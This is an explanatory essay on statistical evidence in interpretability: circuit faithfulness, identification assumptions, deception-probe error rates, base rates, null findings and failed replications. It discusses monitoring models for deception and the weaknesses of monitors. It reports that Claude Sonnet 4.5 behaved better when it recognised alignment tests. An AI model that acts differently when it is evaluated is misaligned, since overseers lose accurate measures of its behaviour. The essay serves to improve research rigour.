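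Other researchers have adopted the benchmark. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses it to compare a new method with published results for older ones. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which three teams entered eight methods. One of the strongest entries scored between 0.01 and 0.08 on almost every combination of task and model it attempted. But on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1 it scored 0.45, much worse than the 0.09 to 0.16 that older methods had scored. So a developer can't vouch for a particular circuit by citing the good benchmark score of the method that found it.

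Standardising the test also doesn't show that it is the right test. Methods that used matched prompts to find circuits beat those that used averages, as Mueller and colleagues had expected, because the benchmark itself uses matched prompts. None of the tasks involves honesty, and the largest model has 8 billion parameters. The invented developer can still borrow the design by fixing the replacement prompts in advance, testing on prompts that weren't used to find the circuit, reporting several circuit sizes, and printing the score of random circuits next to its own circuit's score.

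### Why a high score does not establish the cause

An ablation test supports a causal claim only about the replacement that the researchers made and the prompts they tested. Calling a set of components "the circuit behind the model's honest answers" is a much broader claim. To support it with an ablation test, researchers need identification assumptions, which are conditions that must hold before an experimental result supports a causal claim. Lin and Liu list three for tests of this kind.

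Circuit completeness requires a circuit to include every pathway that contributes to the behaviour. If a model has two parallel circuits for the same behaviour and only one is reported, the reported circuit is incomplete, and a faithfulness score of 100% would not reveal the omission.

Another is pathway exclusivity, which requires that the intervention not switch on a normally dormant pathway, as can happen with the backup heads in GPT-2 Small. Lin and Liu also describe an experiment in which changing activations along the direction that seemed to represent a feature changed the model's behaviour as expected. Changing them along an unrelated direction had the same effect, so the result could not show that the model relied on the original direction.

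The third, metric sufficiency, requires the metric to capture the property that the claim is about. This may be the weakest point in the invented developer's case. A model has to retrieve the true answer before it can favor that answer over the user's suggestion, so heads that only retrieve facts would score well on the test even if they had no effect on whether the model gives users the answers it retrieves.

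Other interpretability methods require different assumptions. Lin and Liu argue that the usual metrics leave these untested as well:

| Evidence | Untested assumption | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turning up an SAE feature changes behaviour | The feature is a basic unit of the model's own representation | The feature combines several simpler concepts |
| A simple causal model predicts what happens when researchers swap activations | The match reflects how the network really works | The search for a match found a spurious one |
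| Ablating the neurons linked to a concept has no effect | The model represents the concept only there | The concept is spread across many parts of the model |

The last of these is especially relevant to safety, because a developer might cite the lack of an effect as reassurance.

### A norm for disclosing assumptions

Lin and Liu propose that papers disclose their assumptions whenever they make causal claims. They borrow the idea from econometrics, where authors are expected to explain early on why their data support a causal conclusion. This has not ended disputes in econometrics, but it gives critics something specific to dispute. The norm has five parts, which the invented developer could follow like this:

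1. State whether the claim is causal. The developer's claim is, because "the circuit behind" honest answers means the circuit that produces them.
2. Name the identification strategy, which is the reasoning that links the experiment to the claim. Here the team ablates the circuit, then separately ablates everything else, and compares both results with random controls.
3. List the assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each. The team would list completeness, exclusivity and the link between its metric and honesty.
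4. Stress at least one of them. The team could ablate the 40 heads and then search for other heads that have begun to influence the answer. It could also test whether the 40 heads matter when the model answers the same questions with no pressure from the user.
5. Say what changes if an assumption fails. If other heads can take over, the developer can still say that it found a circuit involved in these answers, but it can't promise that monitoring those heads would catch a dishonest one.

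Lin and Liu say the norm applies only to papers that use causal language. Researchers who object that interpretability is engineering and doesn't need formal causal reasoning can avoid the norm by describing their results more modestly. Lin and Liu are more worried that authors would paste in standard paragraphs. They say reviewers should look for assumptions that could turn out to be false, but this requires reviewers to have enough time and expertise.

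Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers to show that the norm is needed. None had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, though six partly discussed some assumptions. None included a test that could have refuted its core assumptions, though three had a partial sensitivity analysis. Five treated a metric such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without discussing what else the claim required. A second audit covered 30 papers, and its two coders again found no such section. They judged that 19 to 26 of the papers used a metric in this way, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements.

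The counts of 0 of 10 and 0 of 30 are weaker evidence than they look. Lin and Liu picked the ten papers deliberately and one person coded them, so the first count doesn't estimate how common the problem is. For the 30 papers, the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. They would normally miss a section in the body of a paper, so the zero mostly shows that abstracts don't mention one. The coders also often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on whether it substituted a metric for them, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

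Lin and Liu are also unfair to their main example. They write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 attention heads and never addressed the possibility of parallel pathways. The original paper describes a circuit of 26 heads, says the backup heads were a surprise, uses parallel circuits to explain why faithfulness is not enough, and reports the tests its circuit failed. It has no numbered list of assumptions, but a careful reader could find most of the relevant warnings. The stronger argument for the norm is that few board members or regulators will read that far, and people will repeat the 87% figure without the warnings.

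### Matching the wording to the test

The pilot study by Joshi and colleagues found potentially overstated wording in 53.5% of claims, and its results suggest that circuit research is particularly prone to overstatement. They sorted both methods and wording into three levels: association, the effect of an intervention, and claims about what would have happened in a specific case or about a unique mechanism. In 41% of claims, the wording was one level above the method, typically because researchers had ablated or patched some components and then called them "the circuit". In another 12%, it was two levels above. Overstatement averaged 64% in papers on circuit discovery and 35% in papers on practical applications, which tended to describe how well a tool worked rather than what the model was doing internally.

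The overall figure has a 95% interval of 44–63%, which covers only the uncertainty from the choice of papers. When seven language models scored the same claims with the same instructions, their rates ranged from 34% to 66%. Scoring is difficult partly because researchers have not agreed on what common verbs mean. The study's scoring guide puts "encodes" at the highest level, but its checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim of association.

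The word "necessary" is also ambiguous. Circuit researchers often use it to mean that ablating a component lowers the average score. Joshi and colleagues read it as a claim that, for a given prompt, the output would have been different without the component. A developer can avoid this by reporting the measured drop. The checklist also includes naming the alternatives that have not been ruled out and the conditions to which the result applies.

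Instead of claiming to have found "the circuit", the invented developer could defend this sentence:

> "On 400 factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer, 40 attention heads reproduced 56% or 87.5% of the model's preference for the true answer, depending on how we replaced the rest of the model. Ablating those heads cut the preference by 75%, while ablating random heads cut it by 5%. We have not ruled out that other parts of the model can do the same job, or that these heads only retrieve facts."

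## How uncertain is a finding?

Both faithfulness figures in the fictional developer's corrected sentence would change if the team wrote a different set of 400 questions or searched for the circuit with different settings. Researchers often print an interval next to a score, such as "90% (77–96%)", to show how far off the score could be. The usual interval covers only the error from testing too few cases.

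| Source of uncertainty | Example | Does a standard interval cover it? | What would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few test cases | The team tested its probe on 40 known lies | Yes | More cases |
| Choice of data | All 40 lies were answers to quiz questions | No | Other kinds of lie |
| Choice of settings | The team trained the probe with one pair of prompts, at one layer | No | Repeating the analysis with other reasonable settings |
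| Several explanations that fit equally well | Two different circuits both reproduce the honest answers | No | Interventions for which they predict different results |

### The interval on a probe's score

Suppose the developer's deception probe catches 36 of 40 known lies. Its measured detection rate is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 77% to 96%. If many teams each drew 40 lies from the same source and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the probe's true detection rate for that source. Catching 360 of 400 would narrow the interval to 87–93%. In *AgentDecept*, a real probe caught 21 of 37 deceptive runs, which gives an interval of about 41–71%.

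The formula assumes that the cases are independent. If the team wrote eight scenarios and reworded each one five times, the effective sample size is closer to eight than to 40, so the interval is too narrow.

A team also needs enough harmless cases to set the alarm threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a team needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95% confident that a threshold causes false alarms in no more than 5% of such cases. If the true rate were 5%, all 59 would stay below the threshold only 4.8% of the time (0.95^59). A 1% limit requires 299 cases by the same formula. Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases in a test of agents that use customer-management software, and so set no threshold.

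Even a well-supported threshold may not work on new data. On a benchmark in which hidden instructions are designed to hijack an agent, Gao set thresholds meant to produce 10% false alarms, but two monitors produced 18.7% and 20.0%. At the threshold meant to produce 5% false alarms, another monitor caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, even though its AUROC was 0.92.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured how much a probe's settings affect its performance. They trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B, each with a pair of instructions, one telling the model to be honest and the other telling it to be deceptive. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, while the layer accounted for 2.7% and the training facts for 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

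The test data also mattered a great deal. A probe trained with the standard instructions scored 0.984 on a dataset of lies that the model had been told to tell, but 0.374, worse than chance, on a dataset of lies told under pressure about facts the model knew. Instructions that mentioned pressure raised the second score to 0.697. The 0.697 is a best case, because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. An interval around either of the first two scores would not have helped readers predict the other. The fictional developer could retrain its probe with 20 reasonable pairs of instructions, test each version on several kinds of lie, and report the range of results next to the interval.

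### Rare lies and false alarms

Test sets usually contain many lies, because a team needs them to measure the detection rate. In real use, lies may be so rare that most alarms are false, even with an excellent probe. Imagine that the developer improves its probe until it detects 99% of deceptive conversations and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and that one conversation in 10,000 is deceptive. In a million conversations:

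- 100 are deceptive, and the probe flags 99 of them.
- 999,900 are honest, and the probe flags about 9,999 of them.

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are real. Ignoring how common the behaviour is, known as its base rate, is called the base-rate fallacy. *HALLMARK* (2026) gives an example from AI tools that look for fabricated citations. If 2% of citations are fabricated, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags would be right, compared with 9.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which detected a smaller share of the fabrications but raised far fewer false alarms. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict unethical behaviour, assumes a base rate of 8%. None of the models it tested could catch at least 75% of the unethical cases while getting at least 70% of its alarms right.

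False alarms also accumulate over a long task. Gao calculates that a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step becomes a 40% chance of at least one over ten steps, if the steps are independent. On the same assumption, the *AgentDecept* probe's false alarm rate of 2% per turn becomes a chance of about 28% over 16 turns.

An alarm that is right 1% of the time can still be useful. It narrows a million conversations down to about 10,000, in which deception is 100 times as common. A slower, more accurate check can then examine those. But a board that hears only "99% detection" will probably expect most alarms to be real. Since nobody knows the base rate of deception, the developer should give the expected numbers of real and false alarms for several plausible base rates. For example, if one conversation in 1,000 were deceptive, about 9% of alarms would be real.

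### How much circuits change

A probe's score is a single number, so a range can express its uncertainty, but researchers need another way to express a circuit's uncertainty. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard repeated the search for a circuit many times and measured how much the results overlapped (*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, 2026).

The researchers used three tasks: the name and year tasks from earlier circuit studies, and choosing the verb form that agrees with a noun. They tested GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 1B and its instruction-tuned version. To find circuits, they used edge attribution patching and its variants, which use gradients to estimate the effect of altering each connection. These methods then combine the estimates across prompts and keep the connections that matter most.

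Their main test was the bootstrap. They drew prompts at random from the original dataset, putting each one back after drawing it, so a new dataset contained some prompts several times and others not at all. They made 100 such datasets, ran the whole search on each, and compared the resulting circuits in pairs using the Jaccard index:

> Jaccard index = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one of the circuits

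Scores range from 0 for circuits with nothing in common to 1 for identical circuits. Two circuits that have 20 connections each and share 14 score 14/26 = 0.54. The researchers also recorded each circuit's error, which is the share of prompts on which its answer differs from the full model's.

| What changed | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bootstrap resampling of the same prompts | 0.56 | 44% |
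| New datasets of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

These averages cover different sets of experiments. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the verb task, and without that task the bootstrap average falls to about 0.43. One of the GPT-2 Small circuits had a single connection. The search found it every time, so that circuit scored 1.00. Leaving out only that circuit lowers the bootstrap average to 0.50.

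Surprisingly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than switching to new ones did. For name completion in Llama 3.2 1B, the circuits disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts in the resampling (bootstrap) runs, but on 15% with new datasets. The two conditions may also have differed in other ways.

A circuit can be stable across resamples of the data and still match the model's behavior poorly. On the verb task in Llama 3.2 1B, the circuits found from bootstrap resamples overlapped more than average (0.66) but gave a different answer from the model on 80% of prompts.

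Some of the instability comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 Small and found that it varied between prompts, with a standard deviation often close to half the average effect. With the gradient-based estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

Changing the settings could alter circuits even more. For the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, the researchers compared the circuits from seven configurations with a median circuit that represented all of them. One configuration took the median of the effects across prompts instead of their sum, and used replacement activations from another prompt instead of an average. Its circuit shared only three connections with the median circuit, a Jaccard index of 0.086. The index is low partly because one circuit had 10 connections and the other 28,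 which limited it to at most 10/28 = 0.36. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so their accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. They stress that this threshold is tentative. Only one of their own circuits met it, and that circuit had a single connection.

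The study covers one family of methods and three simple tasks, and its exact calculations are limited to GPT-2 Small. It also counts all connections equally, so a circuit could get a low score even if its core connections are stable and only the peripheral ones change. GPT-2 Small shows some sign of this. Across 330 circuits the researchers found for the year task with varying settings, 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared at least once, but only seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. The fictional developer could therefore report how often each of its 40 heads reappears, as well as the average overlap. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes the same fragility and proposes stability guarantees for circuits.

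### When more data does not help

Méloux and colleagues point out that instability could also come from small samples or rough approximations, so it does not prove that several circuits explain the behaviour equally well. A search can also be perfectly stable even though several explanations fit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistics in interpretability, demonstrates this with a tiny model that has two parallel circuits.

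Components A and B both copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and the model outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Circuits with only A, only B or both are all perfectly faithful, and more data can't distinguish them because they agree on every input. Preferring smaller circuits rules out the one with both, but A and B still tie. If the software always breaks ties in favour of A, every bootstrap sample will produce the same circuit, and the Jaccard index between those circuits will be 1.

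Researchers can separate them with a different experiment, in which they force A to 1 while the input is 0. The full model then outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates. The paper therefore recommends that researchers who can't rule out the alternatives report every explanation that fits, not just the one their method returned.

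### Chance hits in a large search

The position paper takes its title from a brain-scan study by Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to determine what the people were feeling. They then tested 8,064 small volumes of the scan for activity that differed between the photographs and rest. Sixteen volumes, some of them inside the salmon's brain cavity, passed a threshold of p < 0.001, which a result should pass by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. No volumes passed after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

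The developer's feature search has the same problem. If the team screens 30,000 SAE features for a link to deception and keeps those with p < 0.001, it should expect about 30 hits even if no feature is linked to deception.

Two corrections are common. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false hit below 5%, the team would need p < 0.0000017 for each feature, and it would probably miss some real but weak links. The other correction controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of hits that are false. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies it to features linked to sentiment in film reviews. Of the 512 most active features in an SAE with 32,768, the method kept 129 at a target rate of 10%, so about 13 of those could be false. Failing the test doesn't show that the rest are irrelevant, though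 Enkhbayar describes them as noise or spurious correlations. The study covers only one task and one very small model, and its guarantee depends on an approximation of how the features are distributed.

Neither correction fixes every problem with a search. Bennett and colleagues warn that if researchers select the strongest results and then measure their strength on the same data, the measurement will be too high. The team should choose features using one set of conversations, measure them on another, and report how many features it screened, which correction it used, and the result on the second set. A stricter threshold also makes a search more likely to find nothing, which matters if the developer wants to report that result.

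### Would a random network pass the same test?

Correcting for the number of tests was enough to remove the false positives in the dead salmon study, but it often isn't enough in interpretability, because a network with random weights still preserves a lot of information about its input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists methods that have produced plausible explanations of these networks, even though they had learned nothing. The methods include maps of which parts of an input mattered, probes, SAEs, circuit discovery, and methods that match a simple causal model to the network.

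*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia language models with SAEs trained on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described each feature, then used the description to predict where the feature was active. In many settings, these predictions scored similarly for trained and random models, though the gap was clearer in small models. The features still differed, since those in random models mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens, while those in trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

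The position paper asks researchers to run the same analysis on a null model, a version of the network that lacks the mechanism they claim to have found. Different null models answer different questions:

- Random weights throughout the network test whether the result depends on training at all.
- Random weights in the layers above the trained token embeddings test whether the information was already in the embeddings.
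- Shuffled labels test whether a probe could score this well by chance.
- Partly trained versions of the model test whether the result depends on later training.

The paper also suggests random rotations of the activations and random weights in only some layers. Researchers can then calculate how surprising the real result is:

> p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as well) / (number of null models + 1)

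With 20 null models, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If the fictional team retrained its probe on 20 random copies of the model and one of these probes also caught 36 of the 40 lies, p would be 2/21, or about 0.095. That would be weak evidence that the probe relies on anything the model learned.

The paper applies this test to BERT, an older language model. Probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it was already in the tokens, and the random layers preserved it.

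### A precise measurement of the wrong thing

If the developer tested its probe on 4,000 quiz lies and caught 3,600, the interval would shrink to 89–91%, but the probe might still be detecting something other than lying. Kumar's probes scored at least 0.998 and may have been detecting the instruction to lie. If the developer's probe does the same, more data will only give a more precise estimate of how well it detects instructions.

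Relying on intervals is a problem for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as well as probes, because a small error bar on an SAE's score does not show that the SAE has found the model's own concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In their more realistic test, three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. They also trained SAEs on real language models while holding parts of each SAE at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs, and did about as well at changing specific facts in the model (0.73 compared with 0.72).

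Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that a feature's correlation with an output can poorly predict what happens when researchers ablate it. They used correlations to predict whether ablating a feature would raise or lower the model's score for an answer. Among ablations that had an effect, these predictions got the direction right in only 17–35% of cases, compared with 91–97% for predictions from the model's gradients. The correlation-based figure may be below 50% partly because the correlations used only the last token, so the method predicted no change for features that were active elsewhere. In one example, ablating the top-ranked feature barely affected the probability of "Turkish" as the answer, but ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

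The objection is a reason to report more alongside the interval, not to omit it. A board can still see from the range of 77–96% that the 40 cases can't establish a detection rate above 90%. The developer also has to state what the 40 cases were and what else the probe might be responding to. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports 95% intervals for much stronger probes, and it limits its claim to statements that the model believes are false, which excludes statements that are true but misleading.

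## What should be reported when nothing was found or a method failed?

The fictional developer told its board that its deception probe and feature search "found nothing worrying". This is a null finding, meaning that the developer did not find what it was looking for. Researchers often call this a "negative result", but they also use that term when a method does worse than a simpler one or when another team can't reproduce a published result.

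| Result | What it is about | What readers lose if nobody publishes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A search of a model found nothing | The model | They see only the searches that raised an alarm, and can't tell how many of those alarms were chance |
| A method did worse than a simpler one | The tool | They keep relying on the weaker tool |
| A result did not replicate | An earlier claim | They keep citing the original explanation as settled |

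Academic researchers have little incentive to write up null findings or failed methods, because new discoveries do more for their careers. A developer, by contrast, may gladly publish a null finding about its own model because the finding is reassuring, but leave out the facts that readers need to judge how much weight to give it.

### How much a null finding is worth

A null finding is worth only as much as the search's detection rate, the share of real cases that it finds. Suppose the board thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has some form of hidden deception. The team's search finds such deception in 60% of the models that have it, and raises a false alarm in 10% of the models that don't. Out of 1,000 models like this one:

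- 100 have hidden deception, and the search misses it in 40 of them.
- 900 do not, and the search finds nothing in 810 of them.

The search therefore finds nothing in 850 models, and 40 of those (4.7%) are deceptive. In general:

> chance of deception after finding nothing = prior × (1 − detection rate) / [prior × (1 − detection rate) + (1 − prior) × (1 − false alarm rate)]

With a detection rate of 95%, the search would miss only five deceptive models, and the chance of deception would fall to 5/815, or about 0.6%. With a detection rate of 10%, the same as the false alarm rate, the chance would stay at 10%, and the board would have learned nothing. "We found nothing" would be true in all three cases, so the board couldn't tell from that statement alone which case it was in.

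The detection rate is uncertain. If the team measured it by finding planted deception in 12 of 20 test models, the 95% interval is about 39–78%, so the remaining chance of deception could be from about 3% to 7%. That chance also depends on the reader's starting estimate. A board member who started at 30% would end at 16%. The developer should publish the detection and false alarm rates so that readers can apply them to their own starting estimates.

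The probe's success on 36 of 40 known lies measures how often it detects a lie it is given. This is not the detection rate in this calculation, because the search can also fail if the team looks at the wrong layer or never prompts the model in a way that makes it lie.

A detection rate can also fall from one model to the next. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction linked to that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Those tests measured behaviour, but a method for searching a model's internals can become outdated in the same way.

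### No alarms in 300 conversations

Suppose the team also ran its probe on 300 independent conversations and got no alarms. The true share of conversations that would set off the probe could still be as high as about 1%. If it were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no alarms in 300 conversations would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Gao used the same calculation to require 299 harmless cases for a 1% limit on false alarms. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit at about 3/*n* after no hits in *n* independent cases.

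The 1% limit is on how often the probe raises an alarm, and deception could be more common because the probe may miss some of it. If the probe catches 90% of deceptive conversations, up to 1.1% of conversations could be deceptive, and if it catches only half, up to 2%. Even with a perfect probe, the team would need about 30,000 conversations without an alarm to rule out a rate above one in 10,000. The conversations also have to resemble real use, because if all 300 were quizzes, the limit applies only to quizzes.

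### What must accompany "we found no evidence"

Readers need to know what the team searched, with what tool, and how often that tool finds planted cases. The invented developer could write:

> "We searched 30,000 SAE features at one layer for links to deception and ran our probe on 300 customer-service conversations. Neither flagged anything. In a trial run, the same search found planted deception in 12 of 20 test models and falsely flagged 2 of 20 models without it."

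This is only two sentences longer than the original claim, and a board member can use it in the calculation above. The rehearsal is more convincing if the searchers don't know which models contain planted deception, as in a blind audit.

A harder problem is that planted cases may not resemble natural ones. Researchers plant a case by training a model to have, for instance, a hidden goal, so they know the right answer. But a model trained to deceive in a laboratory may deceive more crudely than one that learned to in ordinary training. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail to detect strategic deception.

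Planted behaviour may also appear more often than the natural behaviour it stands in for. In the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, most SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the known features, and almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. A search that relies on an SAE could therefore find a planted behaviour that appears often and miss a natural one that appears rarely. The team can reduce this problem by planting rare and subtle cases as well as obvious ones, and by reporting a detection rate for each kind. It still can't be sure that any of these cases resembles the deception it is worried about.

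Google DeepMind's interpretability team has responded by choosing a more modest goal. It would rather gather evidence about why a model took one harmful action than try to prove that a model is never deceptive. In a companion post, the team describes interpretability as good at producing qualitative insights but weak at being complete or precise. This weakness is a good reason for boards to give null findings little weight unless the developer has measured a high detection rate on varied cases.

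### When a simpler method wins

The same team published one of the best-known negative results about a method. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They expected SAEs to do especially well on unfamiliar data, because a detector that uses only a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples.

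They used activations from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 training prompts. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get around a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, for example because they quoted a dangerous request but asked only for its word count. The team then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. These included jailbreaks, and ways of making harmless prompts look harmful, that were not in the training data.

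The baseline was an ordinary linear probe on the model's activations. It scored an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. The SAE-based detectors did worse:

- A detector that used a single SAE feature couldn't even fit the training data.
- Detectors with about 20 features did well on familiar data but distinctly worse on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had expected.
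- Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.
- A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data than one trained on the activations themselves, so the SAE had discarded relevant information.

SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in an early version of the data. One of the best SAE features for separating harmless from harmful prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions, and removed this and similar clues. The linear probe also benefited from the cleaner data, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge.

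The researchers could not tell why the SAEs did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAEs may have failed to learn the right ones. They wrote that no single negative result should change anyone's mind very much, but their result and similar ones from other teams together persuaded them to give basic SAE research a lower priority. They turned to other work, including comparing models before and after training and studying models with planted deception. They now advise researchers to try the simplest methods first and to develop new ones only after those fail.

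### How later results qualify the verdict

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using a much broader set of 113 classification tasks. In a post about the work, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they describe being misled repeatedly by promising results for SAEs, which disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline. A team that stopped before doing so would have published a positive result. They also remarked that surprisingly few cases of SAEs failing to help with practical tasks had been published.

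*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that these failures all involve concepts that researchers specified in advance. SAEs have done better when nobody knew what to look for, for instance in finding which concepts predict whether people click on a headline. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, similarly describes SAEs in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* as good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but worse than simple methods at detecting or changing a known concept.

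Linear probes don't always generalise well either. Kumar's deception probes went from near-perfect scores to worse than chance on new data. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), linear probes failed on unfamiliar data when the activations had to represent more concepts than they have dimensions. SAEs also failed to recover the underlying variables, but sparse coding, a related method that works out the active features separately for each input, recovered them. It would therefore be wrong to cite the 0.999 as proof that probes are reliable, or the SAE results as proof that no method based on sparse features is worth pursuing.

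The developer was searching for features of deception, a concept the team had specified in advance. SAEs have tended to do worse than simpler methods on this kind of task, so the developer should also report how a simple probe did on the same planted cases. It could still use the SAE to look for problems that nobody thought to specify.

### Two explanations of the same network

Failed replications are harder to report because they involve disagreeing with someone else. The clearest case in interpretability concerns small networks that learned to combine permutations. A permutation of five items is a way of reordering them, and there are 120. Applying two in a row has the same effect as applying a single permutation, which the network has to output. There are only 14,400 possible input pairs, so researchers can check all of them.

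*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concluded that the network represents each of two permutations as a matrix, multiplies the matrices, and finds the permutation that matches the product. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. Nearly every neuron responded the same way to whole sets of permutations, such as all those that put the same item first. The network could identify the answer by combining many neurons, each of which helps rule out a particular item in a particular position. Both papers passed peer review at the same leading conference, a year apart.

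Stander and colleagues devoted a section to the evidence for the earlier explanation and found that most of it fitted their own equally well. They could not find the rest, including any sign of matrix multiplication beyond a trivial case that tracks only whether a permutation is odd or even.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then tested the explanations more strictly in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They reasoned that anyone who understands a network should be able to guarantee a minimum accuracy for it without trying every input. They trained 100 networks and turned explanations into programs that calculate such guarantees. The explanation by Stander and colleagues couldn't guarantee accuracy above 0% for any of the networks. Wu and colleagues also couldn't get a useful guarantee from the matrix explanation, which left a key step of the networks'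 calculation unexplained.

Their own explanation combines the two. The matrices noticed by Chughtai and colleagues shuffle a fixed set of vectors, and this shuffling also makes neurons respond to the groups noticed by Stander and colleagues. Both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not worked out how the neurons combine to produce the answer. With the new explanation, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to test every input.

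Wu and colleagues' method guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, and they say so prominently. When they examined those networks, they found that many did not fit their explanation. They would have missed this if they had relied on the usual experiments. Stander and colleagues had supported their own explanation by altering the network in nine ways and checking the effects. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which they knew that explanation couldn't hold, and the effects were in the same direction. A wrong explanation can therefore pass a set of causal tests.

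### A platform for results that don't fit in a paper

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, use this case to argue that peer review is not enough. They blame the conflict on inconsistent methods, but that is not quite right, because Stander and colleagues deliberately copied the original set-up. The papers conflicted because both explanations were incomplete and most of the evidence fitted either one. The case still supports their main point that someone had to keep checking after both papers were published.

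One proposal is a public platform where researchers could post critiques, replications, negative results and unfinished experiments, and others could comment or continue the work at any time. Each claim would link to its evidence and assumptions. If an assumption turned out to be false, the platform would mark the claim as doubtful and alert the people following it. Researchers would also use the posted results to debate and revise guidelines for auditors.

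Much of this checking already happens, but in places where few readers will find it. Lan and colleagues point to a comment on the forum LessWrong about the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 Small. A researcher retested the circuit with a stricter method and recovered only fractions of the original effect, but people who read only the original paper will see the 87% figure.

Lan and colleagues accept that checking other people's work takes time and brings little prestige, and they hope that public portfolios of reviews and credit for small contributions will help. The time required is a stronger objection to replications, which can take as much work as the original research, than to reporting failures that a team has already documented for itself. Google DeepMind's team published its SAE results as informal notes because it didn't think they would make a good paper, and an earlier update from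 the team included replications and negative results for the same reason.

Low participation is a bigger problem. Lan and colleagues say that the platform depends on active users, and it has none yet. They cite the discussions on LessWrong as a sign of demand, but people who already post there may see little reason to move, and others may not want to post at all. Until someone runs a trial, there is no evidence that the incentives would work.

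Commercial secrecy matters most for safety documents, but Lan and colleagues barely address it. They describe interpretability as a field that does not rely heavily on closed industry structures. That is fair for research on small open models, but outsiders can't replicate a search of an unreleased model. A developer may also worry that describing what its probe misses would help people evade the probe, or that admitting failures would make the company look worse than a rival that says nothing.

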